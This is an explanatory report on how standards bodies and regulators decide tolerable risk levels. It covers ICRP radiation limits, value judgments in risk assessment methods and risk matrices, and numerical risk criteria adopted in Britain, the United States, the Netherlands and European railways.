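The United States has departed from ICRP's recommendations. ORSIF lists an American limit for workers of 50 millisieverts a year, with no lower multi-year average, and a limit for the lens of the eye of 150, where ICRP has recommended 20 since 2011. One reason, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), is that the United States had just finished a long update of its own rules when ICRP issued new recommendations in 1990, and did not think it appropriate to reopen them.

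In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to move further from ICRP's system. American rules require operators to keep doses below a maximum and to keep reducing them to a level that is "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The regulator wants to keep the limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which facilities take stricter measures as doses come closer to the limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding safety rule*). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the change removes ambiguity without lowering the bar on safety. Pappas notes that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. The rule was still pending in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety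 rule*).

ICRP's limits got their legal authority from the governments that adopted them. A committee's lack of a mandate therefore does not by itself prevent it from publishing a figure as a recommendation. But ICRP's success with one hazard, radiation, is limited evidence that a committee could do the same for all machinery.

### Consensus and legal exposure

Committee members who agree on how often a valve fails may still disagree on how many deaths are acceptable, and further tests of the valve will not settle that disagreement. A committee that needs broad agreement can then leave out the figure or risk having no standard at all. The Eurocodes fit this explanation, since they let national authorities set safety values where these "continue to vary from State to State". The explanation is mainly inferred, because committees seldom publish their arguments, although researchers have interviewed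 people who write AI standards about the same problem.

Committees can reach consensus on some questions that involve values. They agree on stopping distances, for example, even though the choice of distance affects how many people a machine will hit. Such a figure may be easier to accept because one member can support it as safe enough and another as affordable, and neither has to endorse a statement about deaths.

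Fear of legal exposure is a less well-supported explanation. The closest Guide 51 comes to it is its advice on the word "safe", which concerns misunderstanding and does not mention lawsuits. A committee could well share the fear of some company boards that a stated criterion will be quoted after an accident. But committees publish stopping distances, which would also be awkward for them if they proved too long. Leaving the figure out of a process standard also moves the exposure to the manufacturer, which must then record the criterion in its own files. Some companies might prefer to cite a committee's number.

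### Do manufacturers benefit?

Manufacturers sit on many of the committees and can also gain from the lack of a figure. Where neither the standard nor the law sets a tolerable level, a company can choose one that its existing equipment already meets. Among the British fuel depots, Company F recommended no new protection under its target of 3 in 100,000 a year, although by its own calculation the tank still needed a fivefold reduction in risk. A target of 1 in a million would have required a reduction of about 150 times, which takes a SIL 2 function. This is an effect of leaving the choice to companies, not evidence that the committee left the figure out for their benefit.

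The main objection to a committee setting the level is that its figure could be laxer than the one a regulator would choose, since manufacturers would help to write it. A company could then defend a poor design by pointing to an international standard. Article 12 of the food safety agreement allows for weak standards by providing that a country that does not apply an international standard to imports should indicate whether it considers the standard too weak. A country could also find it hard to go beyond a weak figure, because Article 3 attaches conditions to measures that give more protection than the international standard.

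When technical bodies did publish figures, these were sometimes stricter than the ones governments chose. ICRP's radiation limit for workers is lower than the American one, and some countries using the Eurocodes chose values that fell short of CEN's targets. But ICRP's members are expert volunteers, so its record is a poor guide to what a committee with many manufacturers would choose.

A default that governments can replace would reduce the danger on both sides, but only where a government examines it. Where no regulator has taken a position, the committee's default would in practice become the limit, which the manufacturer would otherwise choose.

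## Do risk assessment methods make value judgments anyway?

Leaving the tolerable-risk level to others is easiest to justify if the risk assessment method itself is neutral. In that case, engineers and scientists estimate how large a risk is, and governments or companies decide whether to accept it. ISO/IEC took this position in the 1990 edition of Guide 51. In 1983 William Ruckelshaus, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only" (reprinted in the American policy magazine Regulation, 1991).

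Several philosophers of science and risk analysts reject this claim. They argue that people who estimate risks have to decide which mistakes would be worse, which harms to count and whose exposure matters. These decisions affect how much risk people bear, even if the method contains no tolerable-risk level.

### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner compared a drug that might contain a poison with a batch of belt buckles that might have defects. Scientists never have complete proof, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept that the drug is not lethal. Rudner wrote that how sure they need to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". They should demand more confidence for the drug than for the buckles because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. The philosopher Carl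 Hempel later used the term inductive risk for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

The owner of the pressure vessel described earlier decided that the protective function may fail at most once in 200 demands. A valve that fails slightly more often than that still has almost a 30% chance of passing 241 tests in a row, and about a 5% chance of passing 598. Requiring more tests protects the worker better but costs the manufacturer more. The owner's limit doesn't determine how many tests are enough, so whoever writes the standard's test method has to decide.

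### Three readings of the same slides

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that inductive risk arises throughout a scientific study, not only when scientists accept the final conclusion. Her main case is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years at three levels, each ten times the one below, and compared them with undosed rats. Each level had about 50 female rats. Regulators relied heavily on the study's liver tumour results when they set limits on dioxin.

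The researchers first chose a significance level of 5%, meaning they accepted a 5% chance of blaming dioxin for tumours that arose by luck. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Doses in such studies are usually ten times apart, so missing an effect can make the supposedly safe dose at least ten times too high. Larger groups of animals would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

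Pathologists then had to decide which marks on the liver slides were tumours. Different pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, in 1980 for the EPA, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and their counts differed. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree on all the slides, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading. Hiding from the pathologists which rats had received dioxin would have helped, but they could still have recognised the rats given the two higher doses by the visible damage to their livers.

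The last choice concerned doses below those in the study. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, so some scientists inferred that dioxin is harmless below a threshold. Others replied that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a 1% increase. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. Two governments that agreed on how many cancers to tolerate could therefore have set very different limits.

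In Douglas's account, values affect how much evidence scientists should demand, but they don't permit scientists to choose the conclusion they would like. Values matter little when the chance of error is tiny or when an error would have no effects outside the research.

### The Red Book

In 1983 a US National Research Council committee examined whether the government should separate risk assessment from regulation. Its report, known as the Red Book, defines risk assessment as describing the harm that exposure to a hazard may cause. Risk management is an agency's choice among possible regulations, which requires value judgments about how much risk is acceptable and how much cost is reasonable.

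The committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of harm change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of the substance do people take in?
4. Risk characterization: how many people are likely to suffer the harm?

The National Academies' Red Book is a source for the distinction between risk assessment and risk management, but its committee did not claim that assessment is free of policy. Its chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* lists points where the data run out and an assessor has to choose among several plausible assumptions. The committee counted 25 of these in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. For example, assessors must decide whether to count benign tumours as evidence that a substance causes cancer. Some benign tumours probably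 become malignant and others probably don't, and counting them all is often the more cautious choice.

In another example, scientists fitted three mathematical curves to test results for a cancer-causing nitrosamine to estimate the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the highest was 90 times the lowest. Such curves can fit the same results about equally well and still diverge at low doses. An experiment large enough to choose between them is probably impossible. The largest study at the time used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour rates by 1%.

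A National Academies committee concluded that a scientist's choice of assumptions in a risk assessment mixes fact, experience and personal values that "cannot be disentangled easily". It called these choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the political and economic choices of risk management. According to its report's summary, the committee did not want to move risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies, partly because assessors and regulators need to communicate. It recommended that assessors explain in writing why they chose each assumption.

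### Choices inside a standard's method

Safety standards for machines and plants involve the same kinds of choice, such as which harms to count. ISO/IEC Guide 51 allows a standard to cover people only, people and property, or people, property and the environment. If a company assesses a fuel tank under a standard that covers only people, it can leave a leak into a river out of its risk estimate.

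Severity classes also involve value judgments. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts its classes from Britain's National Health Service. The top class covers both an incident that leads to a death and one that affects a large number of patients, so an error that kills one patient gets the same rating as an error that kills forty.

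Anyone who calculates with such classes also has to decide how much worse each class is than the one below. Vatanpour and colleagues used a factor of ten to compare infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The Epstein-Barr virus, which they put in the second-lowest class, was present in 90% of donors and scored 0.9 × 100 = 90. HIV, in the top class, was present in one donor in a million and scored 0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.1. With a factor of 100 between classes, HIV would have scored 100 and ranked slightly above Epstein-Barr. Nobody can tell from data on blood donors which factor is right.

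Averaging can hide the people who are most at risk. The Red Book's list of choices includes which groups should be the main targets for protection. Suppose a factory's emissions expose 1,000 people. Ten are children who each have a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, and the other 990 are adults with a risk of 1 in a million. The average risk is about 1 in 91,000, well below a limit of 1 in 10,000, but each child's risk is ten times that limit. An assessor who reports only the average has in effect decided that the children's higher risk does not matter.

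Engineers can also build a tolerable risk level into a tool. Part 5 of IEC 61508 illustrates the risk graph, a branching chart for choosing a safety integrity level (SIL). The engineer answers questions about how bad the accident would be, how often someone is nearby, whether that person could escape, and how often the accident would happen without the protective function. Someone must first calibrate the chart by deciding what answers such as "rarely nearby" mean and which SIL each branch leads to.

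Suppose a company defines "rarely" as less than 10% of working time. A vessel with a worker nearby 9% of the time might then need a SIL 1 function, while one with a worker nearby 11% of the time might need SIL 2, which is ten times more demanding. To calibrate the chart's branches, the company has to work back from a tolerable accident frequency. Engineers may then use the chart for years without seeing that figure.

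### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with classes of frequency on one axis and classes of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. A matrix is quicker to use than a fault tree and needs less data, but it can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a company calls a frequency high if it is above 10% a year and a severity high if it is above 10 deaths. An accident that is high on both axes gets a high rating, and one that is high on only one axis gets a medium rating. The company compares two possible accidents:

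| Accident | Chance per year | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 11 | High | 1.21 |
| B | 9% | 1,000 | Medium | 90 |

The matrix ranks accident A above accident B, although the expected number of deaths from B is about 74 times larger. If the company followed the matrix and could afford to prevent only one of them, it would choose the wrong one. Adding a class for accidents with more than 100 deaths would fix this case, but two similar accidents on either side of any new boundary would still get different ratings.

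Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such errors are a general problem. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Their results can be worse than random when more severe accidents are also rarer, as they often are.

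Vatanpour and colleagues describe one of Cox's cases, in which a matrix with two classes on each axis rates hazards whose frequency falls steadily as severity rises. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 is high, and a hazard's severity and frequency always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 gets a medium rating, and its risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales gets a low rating, but its risk is about 0.14. The same reversal happens with every pair of one medium and one low hazard, so a company that used the matrix to pick the greater risk would do worse than if it picked at random.

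Vatanpour and colleagues tested this concern on Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 for 12 infections that donated blood can transmit. The more severe infections were generally rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still ranked the medium risks above the low ones, although the largest low risk was about 1,000 times the smallest. They found reversals only after adding hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. But none of the 12 infections had a high or very high risk, so the test covered only the lower part of the matrix.

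Ranking accident A above accident B is a mathematical error that someone with any ordinary view of how bad deaths are could recognize. The value judgments are in the matrix's class boundaries and cell ratings. Cox points out that nobody can classify severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risks. Vatanpour and colleagues quote ISO's guidance on risk assessment techniques, which describes the use of matrices as "very subjective".

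Wilkinson and David (2009), in *Back to Basics*, argue that risk matrices are suitable for ranking risks against one another but not for deciding whether a single risk is tolerable, though they note that some sectors use them that way. A company that colours one corner of its matrix red and refuses to accept any risk in it has adopted a risk acceptance criterion. Cox says some published standards, including the US military's Standard 882C, have encouraged organisations to use matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of two environmental hazards, one of them a fuel leak, in which that standard's matrix ranks the smaller risk higher.

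### Standards that contain a level

Some committees do the risk assessment themselves, as clause 6.1 of Guide 51 permits, and choose a limit. Under clause 6.2, the purpose of determining the tolerable risk is to state what probability and severity of harm are acceptable.

Collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, are an example. ISO's 2016 specification for them, ISO/TS 15066, limits the force and pressure of contact between robot and person, according to InMotion's online guide *Cobot Safety*. Its content is now in *Robotics* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, ISO's standard for industrial robots. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists three forms of collaboration in the new text: the worker guides the robot by hand, the system monitors the robot's speed and its distance from the worker, or the robot may touch the worker but only with limited force.

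To set the contact limits, the committee had to decide how hard a machine may hit a person doing their job. ISO also kept a separate clause that requires the company installing the robot to assess the risk of contact. The limits may also acquire legal force. An annex in the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), presents the standard as a voluntary way to meet the safety requirements of the EU's machinery directive.

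The lightning standard IEC 62305-2 gives typical values for tolerable risk, which a building's designer compares with the estimated yearly risk of a loss from lightning. In the 2010 edition, IEC lowered the tolerable risk of losing cultural heritage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A museum with an estimated risk of 5 in 10,000 a year would need no further protection under the old value, but under the new one the designer has to reduce the risk fivefold. IEC listed this value judgment among the edition's "significant technical changes".

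In the current edition of IEC's *Protection against lightning* (2024), the committee combined loss of human life and loss due to fire into a single risk, which requires some way to weigh deaths against fire damage. According to the scope, the procedure starts after someone has selected an upper limit for the tolerable risk, but the scope doesn't specify who.

### Can scientists leave the judgments to others?

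Rudner's critics reply that a scientist doesn't have to accept or reject a hypothesis and can just report its probability. In the valve example, the manufacturer could report the chance that a bad valve would pass the tests and let the owner decide whether to run more. Rudner anticipated this objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who fault Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise policymakers.

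In a more recent defence, Brian MacGillivray argues that formal uncertainty analysis makes much of the scientist's own judgment unnecessary. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that an analyst who runs several models still has to choose which models and how many. A regulator could easily compare the results with and without a dioxin threshold, but is unlikely to see every borderline slide that a pathologist had to classify.

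MacGillivray also asks what authority unelected scientists have to weigh social consequences. The same objection applies to standards committees. Hicks and colleagues answer that scientists can take the values from legislation or public consultation instead of using their own. This is a good answer to whose values to use, but in giving it they concede that the method contains values.

The evidence does limit many of these judgments. The Red Book committee dismissed one curve that predicted unusually high risks at low doses because it was hard to think of a biological mechanism that could produce them. After the Buncefield explosion, reviewers could reject a low estimate of the ignition probability because large vapour clouds usually ignite.

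The choice of curve affects the result only at some exposures. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rat results apply directly to people and that the limit is a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. If people are exposed to 0.001 parts per billion of the nitrosamine, their risk is below the limit on all three curves. At 1 part per billion, their risk is above the limit on two curves and below it on the other, so the assessor's choice of curve determines whether the exposure meets the limit.

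Assessors can also disclose judgments that evidence cannot settle, so that others can challenge them. The National Academies committee warned that if an agency has no written guidelines, outsiders cannot know which assumptions its assessors usually make. Cox likewise wants companies that use matrices to explain the judgments built into them. Disclosure has limits, though. A pathologist may not be able to explain exactly why a borderline slide looked like cancer, and anyone who wants to check the lightning standard has to pay IEC 430 Swiss francs for a copy.

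A committee can still require companies to identify hazards, record their estimates and compare them with a criterion without favouring any particular level of risk. When the committee adds default assumptions, class boundaries or weights, it influences how much risk people bear. But without them, two companies could reach very different estimates for the same machine.

A regulator who wants to set the tolerable risk level also has to specify part of the assessment method. If the regulator limits the cancer risk from the nitrosamine to one in a million but does not specify a dose-response curve, the assessor can comply by allowing a dose of either 0.03 or 2.7 parts per billion, depending on the curve they choose.

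## How have regulators fixed a number for nuclear, industrial and rail risk?

Public authorities have set figures for tolerable risk at nuclear power stations, chemical plants, fuel stations and railways, usually after an accident or a dispute over a new plant. Some consulted the public much more than others. Britain's general limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the Dutch limit is 1 in a million. The difference is smaller in practice, because British employers must also reduce risks that are already below the limit.

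### Britain: from a coal mine to Sizewell B

British law made employers weigh risk against cost long before anyone put a figure on tolerable risk. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage that miners use. Owners who failed to do so were liable unless they proved that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure (CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal charity).

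In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained how to apply the words "reasonably practicable". The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". This is the test behind ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

Suppose a new roof support would prevent harm worth £1 million over its lifetime. If it costs £1.5 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the owner would probably still have to install it. If it costs £100 million, the owner could refuse. Asquith gave no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. His test has no upper limit on risk, so the owner of a very dangerous mine could in principle satisfy it if every improvement was extremely expensive.

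The request for a limit came from the planning inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, which the lawyer Frank Layfield led from January 1983 to March 1985 (Layfield (1987), in *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*). He found that the nuclear inspectors and the state electricity company used different safety criteria, as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) later acknowledged. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

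The result was the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). The working group was chaired by HSE's director general, and its advisers included a psychologist and the chairman of an industrial gas company. The energy secretary told Parliament that the public had until 6 May to comment (Hansard, 1988), and the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, published all the comments that November. Michael Barnes examined the document at the inquiry into another nuclear station, Hinkley Point C. HSE revised it in 1992.

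Unlike Guide 51, HSE distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect further reductions. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE's figures follow this distinction:

| Level | Yearly risk of death | HSE's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for workers | 1 in 1,000 | The most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept in any industry |
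| Maximum for the public, from any large plant | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| Benchmark for the public, from a new nuclear station | 1 in 100,000 | Broadly achievable and measurable for a new station |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | About the risk of electrocution at home |

Above the maximum, HSE would not allow the activity in ordinary circumstances. Below 1 in a million, it would not ask for further improvements. In between, employers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the higher the risk, the more they should spend in proportion to it. The limit is lower for the public because people living nearby, unlike workers, have no choice about being exposed to the risk, and some are especially vulnerable.

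The workers' maximum risk of 0.001 a year is consistent with the radiation limits in force. HSE put the risk of fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert of radiation. A worker who received 20 millisieverts every year, the average limit that ICRP recommends, would therefore have a yearly risk of 20 × 0.00005 = 0.001. The average nuclear worker received about 1 millisievert, a risk of 1 in 20,000.

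Barnes had wanted stricter limits, including 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE did not read this as a rule for every industry, so it adopted the figure only as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. Barnes also proposed that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE rejected this as a standard because the average depends on which workers the company counts. If 100 maintenance workers each have a risk of 1 in 2,000, adding 150 office staff with almost no risk brings the average down to 1 in 5,000 without making anyone safer.

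Companies well outside the nuclear industry also used HSE's figures when they needed a tolerable frequency for IEC 61508. But HSE did not think its limits settled whether Britain should build reactors, and it left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

### The United States: a tenth of one per cent

In 1954 Congress required the nuclear regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and let the regulator decide what that meant. For two decades the regulator relied on cautious design rules and did not calculate the remaining risk. A method for calculating it appeared only in 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of how it chose its figures.

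In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within two months the NRC's expert advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals, and in 1980 it proposed a trial set. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, later suggested a yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed neighbour, and Chauncey Starr, of the Electric Power Research Institute, suggested an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, which he considered equal to the risks of routine living, and a design target of 1 in 100 million.

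The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, public interest groups and universities. It published a draft for comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final policy in August 1986. The policy has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives show whether a plant meets the goals:

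- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

In the early 1980s, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The objectives therefore work out as:

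prompt death: 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005 a year, or 1 in 2 million

cancer: 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002 a year, or 1 in 500,000

If 100,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant, about 200 of them die each year of cancer from other causes. The plant is allowed to add 0.1% to that, which is an average of 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years. Many industry commenters thought 1% more appropriate, which would have allowed two deaths a year.

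The NRC chose 0.1% because people living or working near the plant would then have no special concern about it. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The figure is thus a judgment about what ought to reassure the neighbours, not a calculated value.

The consultation and trial changed other parts of the policy. The NRC had first planned to average the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would have made a plant look safer because many of those people face hardly any extra risk. The trial version limited large core melts to one in 10,000 years of reactor operation and valued each person-rem of radiation avoided at $1,000. (A person-rem is one rem, or 10 millisieverts, received by one person.) The Atomic Industrial Forum had proposed $100, which it equated with $1 million per life saved, so the NRC's figure implied about $10 million per life saved.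 The advisory committee worried that cost-benefit analysis would come to dominate safety decisions. The final policy contains neither the core-melt limit nor the $1,000 value.

The objectives are less binding than the British limits. The NRC said the objectives do not replace its regulations and cannot be the sole basis for licensing a plant. According to a later NRC paper, the policy was not itself a regulation, but it influenced how the agency decides whether existing plants need safety upgrades.

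### The Netherlands: a line on the map

The Dutch limits came out of a dispute over liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which the Netherlands imported in growing quantities, partly as car fuel. In 1978 an LPG tanker exploded at a filling station in Wijchen. That year the chief environmental inspector issued interim rules that restricted building near such stations by distance, without mentioning probability. They allowed no houses within 25 metres of the tank, two between 25 and 50 metres, and up to 15 between 100 and 150 metres.

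A government committee then considered the whole LPG supply chain, from ports to filling stations. *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023) describes its problem. If safety were the only criterion, the committee would always have to choose the safest option, which might be to have no LPG at all. It could avoid this only by establishing that some remaining risk was acceptable. Its chairman asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop somewhere, and the committee answered with a set of numerical limits, which the government sent to parliament in February 1984.

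About 800 filling stations exceeded the limits. The government had enough money to deal with 204 of them and postponed the rest. Officials drew up the inventory of remaining problems only after a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000 and killed 23 people.

Dutch officials based their limit for individual risk on the age group with the lowest death rate, children of about 10 to 14, whose yearly risk of dying was roughly 1 in 10,000. They decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1% to that risk, which set the limit at 1 in a million a year.

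A 2004 decree applied the limit to location risk (Staatsblad (2004)). This is the yearly chance that a person who stayed at a given spot continuously and without protection would die in an accident with a hazardous substance (Gemeenteblad (2026)). A field has a location risk even if nobody goes there, so officials can draw a line around a plant through all the points where the risk is 1 in a million. The law prohibits houses and schools inside the line (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*).

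Britain uses a similar figure near chemical plants, but as advice. HSE advises against large housing developments where a person's yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose of a chemical exceeds 1 in a million.

The Dutch approach also leaves less room for weighing benefits. The Health Council of the Netherlands pointed out in *Principles of radiation protection* (1994) that government policy set one maximum for every source and ignored benefits, whereas ICRP considers the benefits of an activity essential to justifying it. According to RIVM, the national public health institute, Dutch policy once had a "negligible" level for radiation as well, but the target proved unachievable and officials used the word less and less.

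### Railways: at least as good as before

The European Union needed common figures for railways so that countries could recognise one another's safety approvals. Without them, a manufacturer might have to prove the same signalling system safe under each country's criteria. The Common Safety Method regulation of 2013 gives three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar existing one, or estimating the risk explicitly.

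For explicit estimates, a 2015 amendment set two design targets for the functions of electronic systems. A failure that could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths may occur at most once in a billion operating hours, the same figure that aviation uses. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would run 5 million hours a year in total. If their braking function just met the stricter target, it would fail dangerously about once in 200 years across the fleet.

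The regulation gives these numbers legal force but relies on recognised standards for controlling design and software errors. It also forbids using the targets as an overall safety level for a country's railway.

EN 50126, the rail standard from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, sets out a process for managing safety over a system's lifetime but doesn't impose a tolerable-risk level. An informative annex describes national approaches to choosing one, including ALARP and the French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall"). Under GAMAB, a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one.

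Suppose an existing metro line has two passenger deaths per billion journeys, one from a door accident and one from a collision. A new driverless line with 1.5 door deaths and 0.2 collision deaths per billion journeys would satisfy GAMAB, because the total is lower even though the doors are more dangerous. Under GAMAB, nobody has to justify an absolute number. But it requires good accident records for a comparable system, and if that system is dangerous, the new one may be nearly as dangerous.

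The German principle in the same annex, minimum endogenous mortality, resembles the Dutch reasoning. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows each technical system to add at most a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

### Everyday risks, existing practice and cost

Most of these figures start from the risks of ordinary life, but the authorities decided for themselves what fraction to allow. HSE's limit for the public roughly equals the risk from traffic. The NRC chose a thousandth of the accident risk, the Dutch a hundredth of a child's risk of death, and the Germans a twentieth.

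The baseline risk can also change. More than 5,000 people a year died on British roads when HSE revised its document, and fewer than 2,000 do now. The limit of 1 in 10,000 has stayed the same, so it is now several times the risk of dying in traffic. A limit set as a percentage of the baseline adjusts automatically, but it can become looser. Accidental deaths in the United States have risen since 1986, largely because of drug overdoses, so a strict reading of the NRC's objective would allow reactors to be more dangerous today than it did then.

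HSE's limit for workers and GAMAB are both based on existing practice. Companies can therefore meet them, but this approach treats what people put up with as evidence of what they accept. A roofer or coalface worker may have had few other jobs to choose from. HSE's figure is easier to defend as a ceiling, with most risks reduced far below it under ALARP, than as the risk such workers had agreed to.

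In Britain, cost determines how far below the limit an employer must reduce risk. The Dutch limit on risk to individuals does not take cost into account, but about 600 filling stations kept operating above it because money for them was short.

### False precision and estimates that nobody can check

Critics object that such small probabilities look more exact than they are. HSE made the same point, writing that a calculated chance of 1 in a million should not be taken literally. It means the event is about a hundred times less likely than the risks people can judge from experience, such as dying in a car accident.

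A legal boundary has to be exact, because a house is either inside the Dutch line or outside it. Uijt de Haag and colleagues point out that the calculated risk may change little over hundreds of metres. Suppose it falls steadily from 1.2 in a million at 300 metres from a plant to 0.9 in a million at 600 metres. The line is then at 500 metres. If an analyst raises the assumed accident frequency by 20%, the line moves to about 670 metres, and landowners between the two distances can no longer build homes there.

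Dutch consultants using different software had produced significantly different results in a comparison exercise. The government therefore chose a single program and manual, which the law has prescribed since 2008. This reduced disputes between companies and local authorities and made the calculations easier for inspectors to check. But some of the failure data date from the 1960s, and companies find it hard to get credit for measures that prevent accidents. Users may also mistake identical results for accurate ones. *Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning* (Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2014) concludes that a fixed calculation method "presents a risk".

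Experience can rarely confirm the estimates either. If each of 100 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core melt each year, the fleet has about a 67% chance of going 40 years without one. If the reactors are twice as dangerous, the chance is still about 45%. Forty years without a core melt would therefore be little evidence of which estimate was right.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, compared the accident risk estimates for two Tennessee nuclear plants with the same design and owner. In the owner's original calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at the newer plant, Watts Bar, than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio was two. At least one of the original estimates must have been badly wrong, unless the plants differed far more than their shared design suggests.

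Regulators reply that they don't rely on the totals alone. The calculation makes engineers trace thousands of possible failure sequences, which can reveal a weak point even if the total is wrong. HSE also required backup systems of different designs, and the NRC kept its cautious design rules. The NRC's advisory committee acknowledged that nobody can calculate precise values of risk, but argued that regulators would make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them. These are good reasons to use the figures to compare designs, but weaker reasons to rely on them when a plant only just meets a limit.

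### Very large accidents

A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people are exposed. If a plant gives each of 100 neighbours a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, it causes an average of 0.0001 deaths a year. With 100,000 neighbours at the same risk, the average is 0.1, and a single accident could kill thousands.

HSE tried to set a limit for such accidents by looking at what Britain already tolerated. After safety improvements, the refineries and chemical plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,000 of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a flood overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 was about the highest yearly chance of a major disaster that society would tolerate, and that society might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear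 power, which it could choose to do without.

In 1988 HSE also suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. It dropped this approach in 1992, partly because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and governments would approve stations one at a time. It kept a limit for each plant, but the total risk can still grow as a country builds more plants.

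The Dutch measure group risk, the yearly chance that at least 10 people die in one accident. But Uijt de Haag and colleagues note that the law sets no limit for it, so local authorities weigh it against the benefits of the plant. The NRC's cancer objective uses the average risk to people near a nuclear plant, so it doesn't depend on how many people live there. The NRC left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk.

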